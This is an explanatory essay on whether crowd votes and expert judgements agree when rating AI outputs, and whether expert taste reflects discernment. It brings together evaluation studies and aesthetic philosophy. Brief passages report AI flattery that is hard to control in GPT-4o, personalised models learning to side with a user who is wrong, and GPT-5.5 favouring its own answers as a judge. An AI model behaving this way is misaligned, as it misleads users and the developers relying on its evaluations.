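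One test of the method used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one vote per person. Under Nash learning, which served everybody the same mix, the average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.28, so that group got about 78% of the satisfaction its own best fixed mix would have given it. The new method reduced the distortion to 1.08, or about 93%. The experiment suggests that ignoring groups can cause a noticeable loss with real tastes, although choosing among four coffees is much simpler than writing an answer.

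Personalisation helps only if group membership helps predict what people want. Brodkey and colleagues proved that when it doesn't, the worst-case limit is the same as for a model that treats everyone alike. When almost everyone in a group shares a favourite answer and the model is free to give it, the distortion for that group approaches 1. Personalising for small groups also takes much more data, because a group that makes up 1% of users supplies only one vote in a hundred. Learning its preferences as accurately as those of the whole population takes roughly 100 times as many votes in total.

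Sorting users into groups can also lead to mistakes. Jiang and colleagues note that many existing methods rely on categories chosen in advance, such as demographics or cultural background. A model that predicted a tenant's fluency in English from her name might give her a simplified explanation she didn't need. Tailoring models to users would also make public rankings harder to interpret, because two people voting on the same named model might be judging quite different versions of it.

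The greatest danger of a personalised model is that it would learn a person's mistakes along with their tastes. Pooling many people's votes cancels out some of their errors, as Condorcet's theorem describes, but one person's votes are few and tend to repeat the same errors. Such votes also reward flattery, which OpenAI found hard to control in GPT-4o even with several other training signals. If the tenant prefers answers that side with her against her landlord, a model trained mainly on her votes will learn to side with her even when the landlord is right.

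## Do crowds and experts choose the same winners?

A tenant who votes for a letter that a housing adviser would reject may be making a mistake or may want something different. It helps to know how often crowds and experts disagree before trying to explain why. LMSYS compared them on a small sample of Arena votes in 2024, but the models were so unequal that agreement was easy. Larger comparisons show that crowds and experts often disagree about which of two answers is better, but sometimes still rank the models in the same order.

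### How to compare two groups of judges

Crowds and experts judge differently only if people agree with members of their own group more often than with members of the other. Suppose ten tenants and ten housing advisers read the same hundred pairs of letters, and a tenant and an adviser pick the same letter only 65% of the time. If two advisers also agree with each other only 65% of the time, then being an adviser makes no difference, and people just disagree about letters.

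To compare crowds with experts, researchers need several people from each group to judge every pair, and a record of each person's choice. Few public datasets have both. On Arena, each voter writes their own prompt, so two voters rarely judge the same answers. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) ruled out two other well-known datasets because PRISM assigns one person to each conversation and HelpSteer2 publishes combined ratings without recording who gave them. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) checked 13 datasets and found only one, SummEval, that supports a full comparison of individual ratings. In another of the 13, DICES, 123 people rated every answer, but one model wrote all the answers, so there were no models to rank.

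### Single comparisons

Jha found a suitable dataset that Narayanan had not checked. MultiPref contains 10,461 comparisons among six models, and two crowdworkers and two subject experts judged each comparison. Jha focused on the 2,885 comparisons (28%) in which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts agreed with each other. The two groups' verdicts differed on 23.6% of these. Usually one group called a tie and the other picked a winner, but on 9.2% they picked opposite winners.

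Jha treats 9.2% as a minimum, because people who agree with their own group are probably judging the easier comparisons. Across the whole dataset, the two experts disagreed 50.1% of the time. MultiPref's assumption that members of a group would not vary was clearly wrong.

Disagreement among experts also makes the 9.2% hard to interpret. Suppose all four judges came from one group, each picked the better answer 80% of the time, and nobody called a tie. Any two would both pick the better answer in 64% of comparisons and the worse one in 4%. Split into two pairs, the judges would agree within both pairs in about 46% of comparisons, and in 11% of those the pairs would pick opposite winners. A rate of 9.2% could therefore arise even if crowdworkers and experts judged the same way. A fair baseline would be how often two experts contradict two other experts, but MultiPref has only two experts per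 comparison.

MT-Bench, an older set of 80 questions, comes closer to providing a baseline. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, collected votes on six models from 58 recruits, mostly graduate students, whom they counted as experts. The researchers also voted themselves. In 246 comparisons where each group was unanimous, Jha found that the groups picked opposite winners 8.5% of the time, almost the same rate as in MultiPref. Yet Zheng and colleagues' figures show little difference between the groups:

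| People compared | Agreement on first answers | Agreement on follow-up answers |
|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | 69% | 67% |
| A researcher and a recruit | 65% | 68% |
| Two recruits | 63% | 67% |

A researcher and a recruit agreed about as often as two recruits did. The figures for two researchers come from only 49 votes on each kind of answer, so the study could have missed a modest difference between the groups. Even so, the two skilled groups judged much alike, yet contradicted each other about as often as MultiPref's crowdworkers and experts did. Much of the disagreement in MultiPref may therefore be between individuals and have little to do with expertise.

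Disagreement among experts partly defends the crowd, since another expert might not have predicted an expert's choice much better than the crowd did. But it also weakens the item claim, that a vote usually picks the better of two answers. If two experts disagree half the time, one person's choice, expert or not, is weak evidence of quality.

### Rules for breaking ties

To use all 10,461 comparisons, Jha needed a rule for a group's choice when its two members disagreed. The original analysis favored answer A over answer B, and either answer over a tie. If one expert chose A and the other chose B, the experts' verdict was A. If both crowdworkers chose B in the same comparison, the analysis counted the two groups as picking opposite winners, even though three of the four people had chosen B.

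Jha tried several other rules, with very different results:

| Rule when a group's members disagree | Opposite winners | Kendall's tau between the two rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Choose A, then B, then tie | 29.8% | 1.00 |
| Leave the comparison out | 9.2% | 1.00 |
| Call it a tie | 2.5% | 1.00 |
| Choose B, then tie, then A | 9.4% | 1.00 |
| Choose A, then tie, then B | 16.8% | 0.47 |

The same people's choices can show crowds and experts picking opposite winners 2.5% of the time or 29.8% of the time, depending on how a study handles split verdicts. Anyone comparing agreement figures from different studies needs to know which method each study used.

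Only the last rule changed the ranking, reversing the order of 4 of the 15 pairs of models. Judges in MultiPref favoured answer B over answer A by 1.78 to 1, and this rule turns every split involving B into a tie or a win for A. Jha attributes the change to that imbalance, partly because the mirror-image rule left the ranking intact.

### Why six models are too few

With the other four rules, the crowd and the experts ranked all six models identically, and the two groups in MT-Bench also produced identical rankings. This supports the claim that pooled votes put models in the right order, but groups that judge differently can still produce the same ranking if the models are far enough apart.

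To separate these explanations, Jha measured how much each model's win rate changed when crowd verdicts replaced expert ones. The changes ranged from a loss of 2.1 percentage points to a gain of 2.8, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Two neighbours on the leaderboard change places if the lower one gains on the higher one by more than the gap between them. The difference between two models' changes has a standard deviation of about 2.6 points, so if the changes follow a bell curve:

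P(neighbours swap) = P(Z > gap / 2.6)

Here Z is a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The gaps between adjacent models in MultiPref's ranking of six were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. The pair separated by 0.8 points had a 38% chance of swapping places but did not.

A longer leaderboard has more neighbours, and they are usually closer together. Jha imagined K models spaced evenly across the same 20-point range. If p is the chance that any two neighbours swap, then treating the swaps as independent gives:

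P(at least one swap) = 1 − (1 − p)^(K − 1)

| Models | Gap between neighbours | Chance that two neighbours swap | Chance of at least one swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 6% | 28% |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 20% | 86% |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 34% | 99.97% |

The 28% figure is too low for MultiPref's own leaderboard. One particular pair has a 38% chance of swapping, so the chance of any swap must be at least that high, and putting the actual gaps into the formula gives about 60%. Jha also got 28% by resampling the comparisons at random and ranking the models again. But that method measures how much the ranking depends on which comparisons happened to be in the dataset, so the match may be a coincidence.

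Some of the measured change also comes from random disagreement rather than the difference between crowds and experts. Each model took part in roughly 3,500 comparisons, so random disagreement alone would shift its win rate by about 1 point. Allowing for this reduces the ten-model figure from 86% to about 80%, which is still high.

However, a single swap is a strict test. On the evenly spaced twenty-model leaderboard, the same formula implies that about 13 of the 190 model pairs would change order, giving a Kendall's tau of about 0.86. The crowd and the experts would still agree on which models were strong and which were weak, but they would often disagree about which of two neighbouring models was better.

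The 2.6-point difference in win rate between MultiPref's crowdworkers and experts equals about 18 rating points on Arena. If Arena's voters differed from experts by as much, the models in first and second place on its November board, 7 points apart, would have about a one-in-three chance of swapping places under expert judges. The first and fifteenth, 34 points apart, would have about a 3% chance. These figures are only a rough guide to the size of the problem, because Arena's voters judge their own prompts and nobody has run this test on them.

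### When the crowd's ratings don't separate the systems

The crowd did much worse in SummEval, where 16 computer systems each summarised the same 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers rated each of the 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. SummEval found almost no correlation between the two groups' average ratings. Narayanan examined what each group had responded to.

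Narayanan used a statistic called η² (eta squared), the share of the variation in ratings that a grouping explains. If every summary from one system scored 5 and every summary from another scored 2, the system would explain all the variation. The results across the four criteria were:

| Source of ratings | Variation explained by the system | Variation explained by the article |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 18–34% | 5–23% |
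| Crowdworkers | 0.6–1.2% | 11–16% |
| Expected by chance | 0.9% | 6.2% |

The crowd's ratings depended to some extent on which article a summary came from, but not on which system wrote it. The ratings were therefore useless for ranking the systems, and more ratings of the same kind would not help.

The crowdworkers agreed with each other too much for careless clicking to explain the result. One crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four. Narayanan found that neither the length of the summary nor the overall quality that experts saw in it explained this agreement. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, found that crowdworkers gave a summary similar ratings on all four criteria, whereas experts distinguished between the criteria. That suggests the crowdworkers were rating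 a general impression, but it doesn't show what gave them that impression.

The pattern is odd enough to raise doubts about the data. If someone had accidentally attached the crowd's ratings to the wrong summaries of the same article, crowdworkers would still agree with each other, and their ratings would still depend on the article but not on the system that wrote the summary. Narayanan confirmed that the data reproduced published figures for agreement among raters, but such an error would not change those figures. There is no direct evidence that one occurred.

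The experts also had a second, corrective round in which they could see each other's first ratings. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), rose from 0.41 in the first round to 0.71 in the second. The crowdworkers, who had only one round, scored 0.49, so they agreed with each other slightly more than the experts did before seeing each other's ratings.

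SummEval is also a poor guide to pairwise votes because its raters scored each summary out of five. Arena's founders chose comparisons to avoid that kind of grading.

### An earlier result from machine translation

Machine translation researchers had met the same problem by 2021. The field's annual competition, WMT, relied partly on crowdworkers to rank translation systems. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators re-rate ten sets of English-to-German translations and ten sets of Chinese-to-English translations. Some sets came from human translators and the rest from machines.

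The rankings changed a great deal. For Chinese to English, WMT's crowdworkers had ranked a human translation last of nine, while the professionals ranked both human translations above every machine translation. But the two groups had done different tasks, because WMT's crowdworkers compared each translation with an existing English version instead of the Chinese original. Freitag and colleagues therefore also asked crowdworkers and professionals to rate the translations on the same 0-to-6 scale, so that the rating method could not explain the difference.

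On that scale, the two groups' English-to-German rankings were similar, with only 3 of the 45 pairs in opposite orders (Kendall's tau of 0.87). For Chinese to English, they reversed 17 pairs and tau was only 0.22. The crowd's average ratings for eight of the ten Chinese-to-English sets lay within 0.12 points of each other, so small errors could easily change their order. The crowd also gave only one rating per passage, while the professionals gave three. Even so, the crowd missed a large difference, ranking one of the two human translations seventh when the professionals rated both well above the best machine.

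The English-to-German test included human translations that linguists had reworded with unusual synonyms and sentence structures. Professionals ranked this set third, ahead of every machine system, while the crowd ranked it fifth. Freitag and colleagues concluded that crowdworkers prefer literal translations that are easy to check. This resembles typicality bias, a preference for familiar wording, although here the professionals considered the unusual version better.

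Professionals disagreed about individual passages too. When a separate group of translators marked every error, their ranking of the systems almost exactly matched the one from the 0-to-6 scale, but the two sets of scores for individual passages had a correlation of only about 0.5. As in MultiPref, noisy judgements of single items added up to a stable ranking, though in these translation tests the crowd's ranking sometimes differed from it.

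### Which group AI judges resemble

Developers often use an AI model as a cheap substitute for human judges, and defend the choice by reporting how often the model agrees with people. If crowds and experts differ, that agreement rate depends on which people the developers asked. Evidence conflicts on whether AI judges are more like crowds or experts.

Jha tested three open models on MultiPref and found that each agreed with the crowd's verdict more often than with the experts', by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points. These figures cover only comparisons where the model gave the same verdict after Jha swapped the order of the answers. Across all comparisons, the gap was between 2.2 and 4.3 points, and for two of the models the margin of error around it extended to zero.

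Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, found a larger gap in the same direction. They wrote 25 prompts on diet and 25 on mental health, then asked dietitians, psychologists and ordinary users to choose between two models' answers. GPT-4, acting as judge, agreed with ordinary users 80% of the time, with dietitians 64% and with psychologists 60%. Experts agreed with each other 73% of the time. In each field, the difference between GPT-4's agreement with ordinary users and its agreement with experts is only four or five prompts.

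The experts' comments help explain the gap. One psychologist called an answer "Like harmful, bad" because it suggested a likely diagnosis from a few vague symptoms. GPT-4 often missed such dangers and tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer. Experts preferred short answers that a worried client could follow.

On SummEval, AI judges were much closer to the experts. Narayanan's largest judge had an average correlation of 0.55 with the expert ratings and 0.04 with the crowd's. Larger versions of the model generally matched the experts better, but none matched the crowd. Haldar and colleagues tested two newer models and measured agreement with the experts by Krippendorff's alpha:

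| Criterion | Crowd and experts | Gemma 3 and experts | Qwen 3.5 and experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Consistency | −0.35 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Fluency | −0.39 | −0.38 | −0.19 |
| Relevance | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

Fluency is an exception partly because the experts gave 86% of summaries full marks and the AI judges marked more harshly. The judges still tended to rank the summaries in roughly the same order as the experts.

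Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) found a similar result for emotional support in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*. They had experts, crowdworkers and AI models rate 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another responded. The typical kappa was 0.58 between experts, 0.60 between experts and an AI judge, and either 0.20 or 0.33 between experts and the crowd, as the paper gives both figures. Crowdworkers were generous in their ratings; for example, experts considered the reply "we all wish things were different" dismissive, but one crowdworker thought it validated the other person's feelings.

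The conflict may come from the question the judges had to answer. They rated specific qualities such as coherence on SummEval and in the empathy study, but chose the better answer overall on MultiPref and in Szymanski and colleagues' main test. An overall choice leaves more room for a preference for detail, which AI judges may share with the crowd. But specific criteria don't always make AI judges resemble experts. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) had AI models repeat medical specialists' comparisons, which covered criteria such as accuracy and clinical usefulness. The AI judges mostly agreed with the specialists on the best model, but not on the order of the others. GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers so strongly that its ranking correlated negatively with the specialists' (Kendall's tau of −0.2).

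The quality of the crowd's ratings probably matters more. On SummEval, those ratings were unrelated to which system had written a summary, so any judge that noticed differences between systems would match the experts better. On MultiPref, both groups ranked the models identically, so an AI judge could agree with either, and small differences in taste or consistency could decide which it matched better. Jha suggests that these models may have learned the crowd's preferences from training data supplied by paid crowdworkers, but has not tested this. Nobody has run the same AI judge on both datasets, so the explanation remains uncertain.

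An AI judge cannot be used to settle whether votes track quality. A developer could report that the same judge agrees with "humans" well or hardly at all, depending on whether they compare it with SummEval's crowd workers or its experts.

### What this means for the claims about votes

The evidence that crowdworkers judge individual items worse than experts is weak. MultiPref and MT-Bench show that individual verdicts are unreliable even among experts, but they don't show that crowdworkers are much worse. The empathy study does suggest this, but only if the experts' ratings are correct. On six of nine measures, crowdworkers' ratings were closer than experts' to how supported the people seeking help had felt. Kumar and colleagues caution that crowdworkers and help seekers may both simply have rated generously. Still, the help seekers' ratings are some evidence of whether the messages comforted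 them.

The best-supported claim is that crowds can rank systems much as experts do. They did so for MultiPref's six models and most of the English-to-German translations. They failed when the differences were small or hard for them to see, as with the Chinese-to-English translations, and they produced no usable ranking on SummEval. A crowd's ranking is most trustworthy when the differences are large and some expert ratings of the same kind of work confirm it.

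None of these experiments tests the claim that training on votes makes a model better, because nobody trained one model on the crowd's choices and another on the experts'. The two models could turn out very different even if the groups differ only slightly. Suppose 55% of crowdworkers prefer one of two answers and 55% of experts prefer the other. If both models start out equally likely to give either answer and are trained with a KL penalty weight of 0.1, each would end up giving its own group's favourite 88% of the time. Such a small disagreement between the groups could easily leave a six-model leaderboard unchanged.

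## Is expert judgement discernment or another taste?

A housing adviser who rejects a letter for giving the wrong deadline can show the tenant the law, but an editor who prefers one wedding speech to another has no standard as definite to cite. If most people choose the other speech, the editor may have noticed a fault they missed or may have a different taste.

Many people doubt that either side in a disagreement about beauty has to be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetics and Cognitive Science* (2022) describes a survey that collected more than 2,000 responses in 19 countries to an imagined disagreement about whether something was beautiful. In every country, the least popular answer was that one person was right and the other wrong. Critics have questioned the study, but anyone who treats expert taste as the measure of quality still has to justify doing so.

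### Good judges

The best-known explanation comes from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste*. Hume agreed with sceptics that beauty is a feeling in the observer, not a property of the object, but denied that this makes all tastes equal. He argued that nobody takes seriously the opinion that John Ogilby, a minor poet, wrote as well as Milton, and that people treat tastes as equal only when the works are close in merit.

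Hume's standard is the shared verdict of good judges. They perceive small differences, have long practice, have compared many works, put prejudice aside, and have the sense to ask how well a work serves its purpose. Hume illustrates the first quality with a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste a cask of wine. One detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron, and everyone laughs at them. When the cask is emptied, an old key on a leather strap is found at the bottom.

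The key proves that the two men tasted something real, but not that a hint of leather makes wine worse. Hume thought that good judges notice small amounts of the things that generally please or displease people at full strength. Flattery seems to fit this account, since people rated AI answers lower once the flattery became obvious. A tester who objects to a trace of it may be detecting something that most users would also dislike if they noticed it. But people enjoy some things, such as salt in soup, only in small amounts, and encouragement in an answer may be similar.

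Hume also accepted that some differences in taste are nobody's fault. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and no standard can show which age has the better taste. His view therefore allows people to prefer different good works without making every preference equally good.

### Taste as a mark of class

In *Distinction* (1979), the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu instead explained expert taste as a mark of social position. His surveys of more than a thousand people in France found that preferences in music, painting and photography varied with education and family background. For example, highly educated people were more likely than others to say that cabbages could make a beautiful photograph, and generally less likely to say so of a first communion. Bourdieu argued that families and schools teach these preferences, and that people who have learned them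 mistake them for natural good judgement.

Bourdieu's view is compatible with experts noticing real features of a text. Someone who studies creative writing gets better at noticing clichés, but also learns that it is embarrassing to admire them, which may only be a convention of the profession.

Both explanations predict that experts will agree with each other. Good judges should agree because they perceive the same merits, but people from similar schools should also agree because they learned the same preferences. Other evidence separates the two explanations better:

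| Evidence | If experts discern quality | If experts share a learned taste |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Experts with different backgrounds reach similar verdicts | Experts agree mainly with people trained as they were |
| Features that others miss | Other people care about them once they notice them | Other people notice them and still do not care |
| Time | Verdicts last, and familiarity brings novices closer to the experts | Verdicts follow fashion, and familiarity makes novices like whatever they see |

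### Trained readers and AI prose

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared the judgements of 28 people from leading American creative writing programmes with those of 516 college-educated general readers. The trained group also wrote the human passages, though nobody judged their own work. Each passage imitated one of 50 well-known authors, including Margaret Atwood and Han Kang, in up to 450 words. For each author, the writers worked from 20 excerpts, a description of the style and an outline of the passage's content. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions. Pairing each human passage with an AI one produced 150 pairs.

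Three trained readers and 19 general readers judged each pair without knowing who had written which passage. They chose the better-written passage and, in a separate task, the one closer to the author's style. Everyone had to explain their choices in two or three sentences, and the researchers excluded people who rushed. The study collected 10,920 judgements, including those from a second round with specially trained models.

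The two groups disagreed sharply about quality. The odds ratio for choosing the AI passage was 0.13 among trained readers, who strongly favoured the human writing, and 1.82 among general readers, who favoured the AI. These ratios make the preferences look stronger than they were, because they divide the AI passage's odds of being chosen by the human passage's odds. One of the two always wins, so if p is the AI's share of the choices:

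odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

An odds ratio of 0.13 therefore means that trained readers chose the AI passage about 27% of the time, and not the 12% that odds of 0.13 would normally imply. The same formula reproduces the shares that Chakrabarty and colleagues report for the second round. The full results are:

| Readers and type of AI | Odds ratio for quality | AI's share | Odds ratio for style | AI's share |
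|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained readers, prompted AI | 0.13 | 27% | 0.16 | 29% |
| General readers, prompted AI | 1.82 | 57% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Trained readers, fine-tuned AI | 1.87 | 58% | 8.16 | 74% |
| General readers, fine-tuned AI | 5.42 | 70% | 16.65 | 80% |

In the first round, trained readers also agreed with each other about quality much more than general readers did, with a kappa of 0.41 compared with 0.08. At those levels, two trained readers would choose the same passage about 77% of the time, and two general readers about 55%.

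The general readers may seem to have chosen almost at random, but pooling changes the picture. If kappa, κ, is roughly the correlation between two readers' choices, the expected correlation between the average verdicts of two panels of k readers is:

kκ / (1 + (k − 1)κ)

This gives 0.62 for panels of 19 general readers and 0.68 for panels of three trained readers. Pooling made the general readers' verdicts nearly as repeatable as the trained readers', but the general readers still favoured the AI. Random choice cannot explain that preference, so they must share either a taste or a mistake.

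The groups differed in pay as well as training. Trained readers earned $75 for every ten judgements of quality, while general readers earned about $15 an hour, so some of the gap in results may reflect how much care people took.

### The reversal after fine-tuning

For the second round, Chakrabarty and colleagues bought the complete works of 30 living authors from the original list and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's books. They cut the books into excerpts, had GPT-4o describe what each contained, and trained the model to produce the excerpt from the description. They left out the passages that the writing tasks were based on and checked that the models had not copied the originals. Each model wrote one passage, which the researchers paired with the three human imitations of the same author.

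Trained readers now chose the AI passage 58% of the time for quality and 74% of the time for style. General readers preferred it by wider margins.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that trained readers are simply snobs who automatically favour writing by people like themselves. They slightly preferred the machine's passages, even though their colleagues had written all the human ones. Human writers also had no fixed advantage in this task, since training the model further on the right books was enough to remove it.

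The trained readers' kappa for quality, which measures agreement beyond chance, rose from 0.41 to 0.67, although their choices were now split fairly evenly between human and AI writing. Two readers choosing at random in those proportions would have agreed about 51% of the time, but the trained readers agreed about 84% of the time. They were evidently responding to the merits of particular passages rather than following a general preference for human or AI writing.

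A more careful version of Bourdieu's view fits this result. Many of the 30 authors have won major prizes, so models trained on their books would learn a style that creative writing programmes teach people to admire. But general readers had no such training, and they also favoured the AI more in the second round (70%, compared with 57% in the first). If literary prose appealed only to people who had studied it, imitating it more closely should not have increased its appeal to general readers. However, the general readers had all been to college, so they may have picked up some of the same taste there.

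### Clichés as faults and as giveaways

Fine-tuning also made the AI passages harder to recognise. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97% of the prompted passages, 3% of the fine-tuned ones and none of the human ones. In the first round, trained readers were less likely to choose passages with high detection scores, but general readers were not. Because Pangram separated human and AI passages almost perfectly in that round, its score showed little more than whether a passage was written by AI. We therefore can't learn much from the correlation about what the trained readers disliked.

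A more specific explanation is that trained readers disliked clichés. Chakrabarty and colleagues estimated that cliché density accounted for 16.4% of the link between detection scores and trained readers' choices in the first round. After fine-tuning, the figure was 1.3%, indistinguishable from zero. Together, the three writing features they measured accounted for only about a quarter of the link in the first round, so most of what put the trained readers off remains unidentified.

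Trained readers may have rejected clichés as bad writing, or they may have recognised the AI's style, even with the author's name hidden, and marked it down for that reason. Fine-tuning removed both the clichés and the signs of AI authorship, so the reversal fits either explanation. Adding clichés to the human passages would help to distinguish the two. If trained readers still thought a human had written the altered passages but liked them less, they would be objecting to the writing itself.

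The readers' written explanations do not settle the matter, because people cannot always explain their own taste accurately. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the reasons people give for aesthetic preferences often seem to be invented, and concentrating on reasons can make someone a worse judge.

The reversal also rests on only 30 AI passages and 270 quality judgements by trained readers. The margin of error puts the AI's share of those judgements between about 52% and 63%. The human writers had 20 excerpts to learn from, whereas each fine-tuned model had an author's complete works. The writers and models were all imitating other authors, and 450 words are too few to show whether a writer can sustain a plot or a character. The models dated from 2024, so the 27% figure may not apply to current ones. The trained readers came from similar American programmes, so their agreement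 does not show that experts with different backgrounds would reach the same verdicts.

### Experts who change their minds

Experts can score the same work differently on different occasions. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026), nine experts from language research and the IT industry scored AI-generated business proposals on criteria such as innovativeness and market size. About three months later, they scored some of the proposals again. Of the repeated scores, 37.5% stayed the same, 37.5% rose by a point and 25% fell by a point.

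All three percentages are multiples of 12.5%, so the second round may have covered very few scores. If a larger test gave the same result, a one-point disagreement between two experts would mean little, because the same expert's scores can change by that much from one season to the next.

Critical verdicts can last even when individual scores are unstable. Hume's example was Homer, whose reputation had survived two thousand years of changes in government, religion and language. Over such a period, individual critics' errors can cancel out, much as random mistakes do in a large vote. AI developers, however, usually need a verdict from a few experts within weeks.

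Experts also struggle to describe their standards. Lin and colleagues tried to make a small AI model imitate each expert's scoring. For seven of the nine experts, adding the expert's own description of their criteria made the imitation less accurate than using only their professional background. The experts may have relied on knowledge that they could not put into words, or made up tidier rules afterwards. The model may also have used the descriptions poorly.

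The model matched the experts' exact scores 36% of the time on technical validity but only 4% of the time on innovativeness. Lin and colleagues suggest that experts can judge technical validity mostly from the proposal itself, while innovativeness requires outside knowledge and a view about what matters. But the model did almost as well on market size (34%), which also seems to require outside knowledge.

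### Agreement that training creates

Experts who train together may learn to make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Is Not Quality* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2026), three trained people and five AI models sorted 2,560 messages that teachers had sent to an AI service. They could give each message any of 72 labels, such as "Unit Planning". Before starting, the three people practised together, discussed difficult cases and wrote down shared rules.

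Liu and colleagues measured agreement between two judges by dividing the number of labels both applied to a message by the number either applied. Agreement averaged 0.52 between two people and 0.30 between a person and an AI model. Researchers who treat trained people as the standard would conclude that the models did worse.

Another education researcher then compared sets of labels without knowing who had produced them. In 515 comparisons, the researcher clearly preferred either a person's labels or a model's, and chose the person's 51.5% of the time. For some labels, the researcher preferred the models' choices even though the people had agreed with each other fairly well. For example, when only a model had applied the label for English language skills, the researcher agreed with it 61% of the time, compared with 30% when only a person had. Liu and colleagues concluded that the people had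 shared an overly narrow interpretation of such labels.

This is Bourdieu's worry on a small scale. People who learn rules together tend to agree, whether or not the rules are good. But the evidence that these rules were bad comes from one researcher, and another might have agreed with the original group. The researcher also chose between whole sets of labels, so a label could have been chosen because of the others in its set.

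Agreement among the trained readers of AI prose is therefore weak evidence of discernment by itself. The general readers' warmer response to the fine-tuned passages is better evidence, because those readers had not learned the same rules.

### The effect of repeated exposure

If taste is mostly habit, people should come to like whatever they see often. In a study reported in 2003, the psychologist James Cutting briefly showed Impressionist paintings to students during a university course, with lesser-known works appearing four times as often as famous ones. The students later chose the lesser-known works more often than students who had not seen them in class. Famous paintings might therefore stay famous partly because museums and textbooks keep showing them.

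Cutting's paintings were all well regarded, so Meskin, Phelan and colleagues (2013), in *Mere Exposure to Bad Art*, tried the experiment with paintings that critics dislike. They compared landscapes by John Everett Millais, a respected Victorian painter, with works by Thomas Kinkade, an American painter whose work critics have called kitsch. According to *University of Tennessee lecturer investigates response to 'bad' art* (2013), 57 students saw some paintings more often than others over seven weeks of classes, then rated 60 images out of ten. The more often they had seen a Kinkade, the less they liked it. Meskin compared the paintings to badly made ale, whose faults a drinker may not notice at the first sip.

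The Tennessee release reports no significant change in liking for Millais, while the University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it* says students liked his paintings more. The fall in liking for Kinkade is safer to rely on, and it is enough to show that exposure does not always increase liking. It also fits Hume's remark that a "florid and superficial" beauty pleases at first but soon becomes tiresome.

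The experiment is weaker evidence that critics recognise bad art. It tested only one painter whom critics consider bad, and good things can also become tiresome with repetition, as jokes do. *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?* (Meskin, Moore and colleagues, 2013) reports that the researchers considered another artist, Armen Eloyan, for a follow-up. They dropped Eloyan's paintings after coming to like them, which they took as a sign that the paintings were not bad. If researchers stop counting a painting as bad whenever people come to like it, no experiment can show that exposure makes people like bad art.

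The philosopher Bence Nanay, in *Perceptual learning, the mere exposure effect and aesthetic antirealism*, points out that Cutting's students usually rated each picture in less than a second, whereas the philosopher Richard Wollheim spent an average of two hours looking at a painting before judging it. Nanay also notes that both experiments measured how people felt about the particular pictures they had already seen. Exposure would threaten expert authority more if it taught people to like new works in a familiar style. As an illustration rather than a measured result, Nanay suggests that this happened to film critics who trained on Antonioni and Bergman in the 1960s and now admire Béla Tarr and Abbas Kiarostami, whose films have similar compositions.

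Later evidence suggests that exposure affects taste less than Cutting's experiment implied. *The Roles of Implicit and Explicit Memory on Aesthetic Experiences* (Smith, 2025) found that repeated viewing of abstract paintings did not make people like them more or feel more moved by them. After three repetitions, people felt less moved.

Familiarity could make a style of AI writing more or less appealing. Typicality bias would make a common style more attractive, but readers may turn against words such as "delve" once they associate them with AI, as Juzek and Ward suspected. A pairwise vote usually records a first impression of two answers, so a style that readers like at first can win many votes before they tire of it.

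### Lay readers and AI poetry

Readers have also rated poems without knowing who wrote them. In *Beauty Is Human* (2026), people who received no information about authorship rated AI poems 5.30 out of seven on average, compared with 4.18 for human poems. They thought a human had written the AI poems 61% of the time, compared with 55% for the human poems. Czech readers in *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025) also liked AI poems more, giving them an average score of 2.0, compared with 1.4 for human poems.

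The preference is not universal. In the haiku study *Authorship attribution and aesthetic evaluation of AI poetry* (2026), AI and human poems received similar ratings. The choice of poems also matters, since *Beauty Is Human* used only ten. The preference was smaller in a much larger group reading prose. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a *New York Times* quiz in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred AI passages to human ones.

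Prestige affects these ratings, as Bourdieu would expect. *Beauty Is Human* found that people rated poems 0.81 points higher when told that named poets had written them than when told that an AI program had. That is a large effect for a label, though smaller than the 1.12-point lead the AI poems had without one. The Czech readers also gave lower ratings to poems they believed were AI-generated, but some may have decided a poem was AI-generated because they disliked it. Arena's anonymous voting avoids the simplest form of this prestige bias.

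Literary experience did not reliably help people identify poems written by humans. In *Creating a digital poet* (2026), 50 humanities students and graduates attributed to a human 54% of the poems by established poets and 52% of the poems by an AI. In *Beauty Is Human*, people who wrote poetry were no less likely than others to assume that a human had written a poem they liked. But recognising an author is different from judging a poem, and a good critic could rank poems sensibly without knowing which ones came from a machine.

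Training people to recognise AI text does not necessarily change what they like. In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, feedback helped readers identify AI writing, but they still found the AI text easier to read about 70% of the time, about as often as readers who received no feedback. They may have been right, since AI text is often easy to read, and nobody had taught them to look for its faults.

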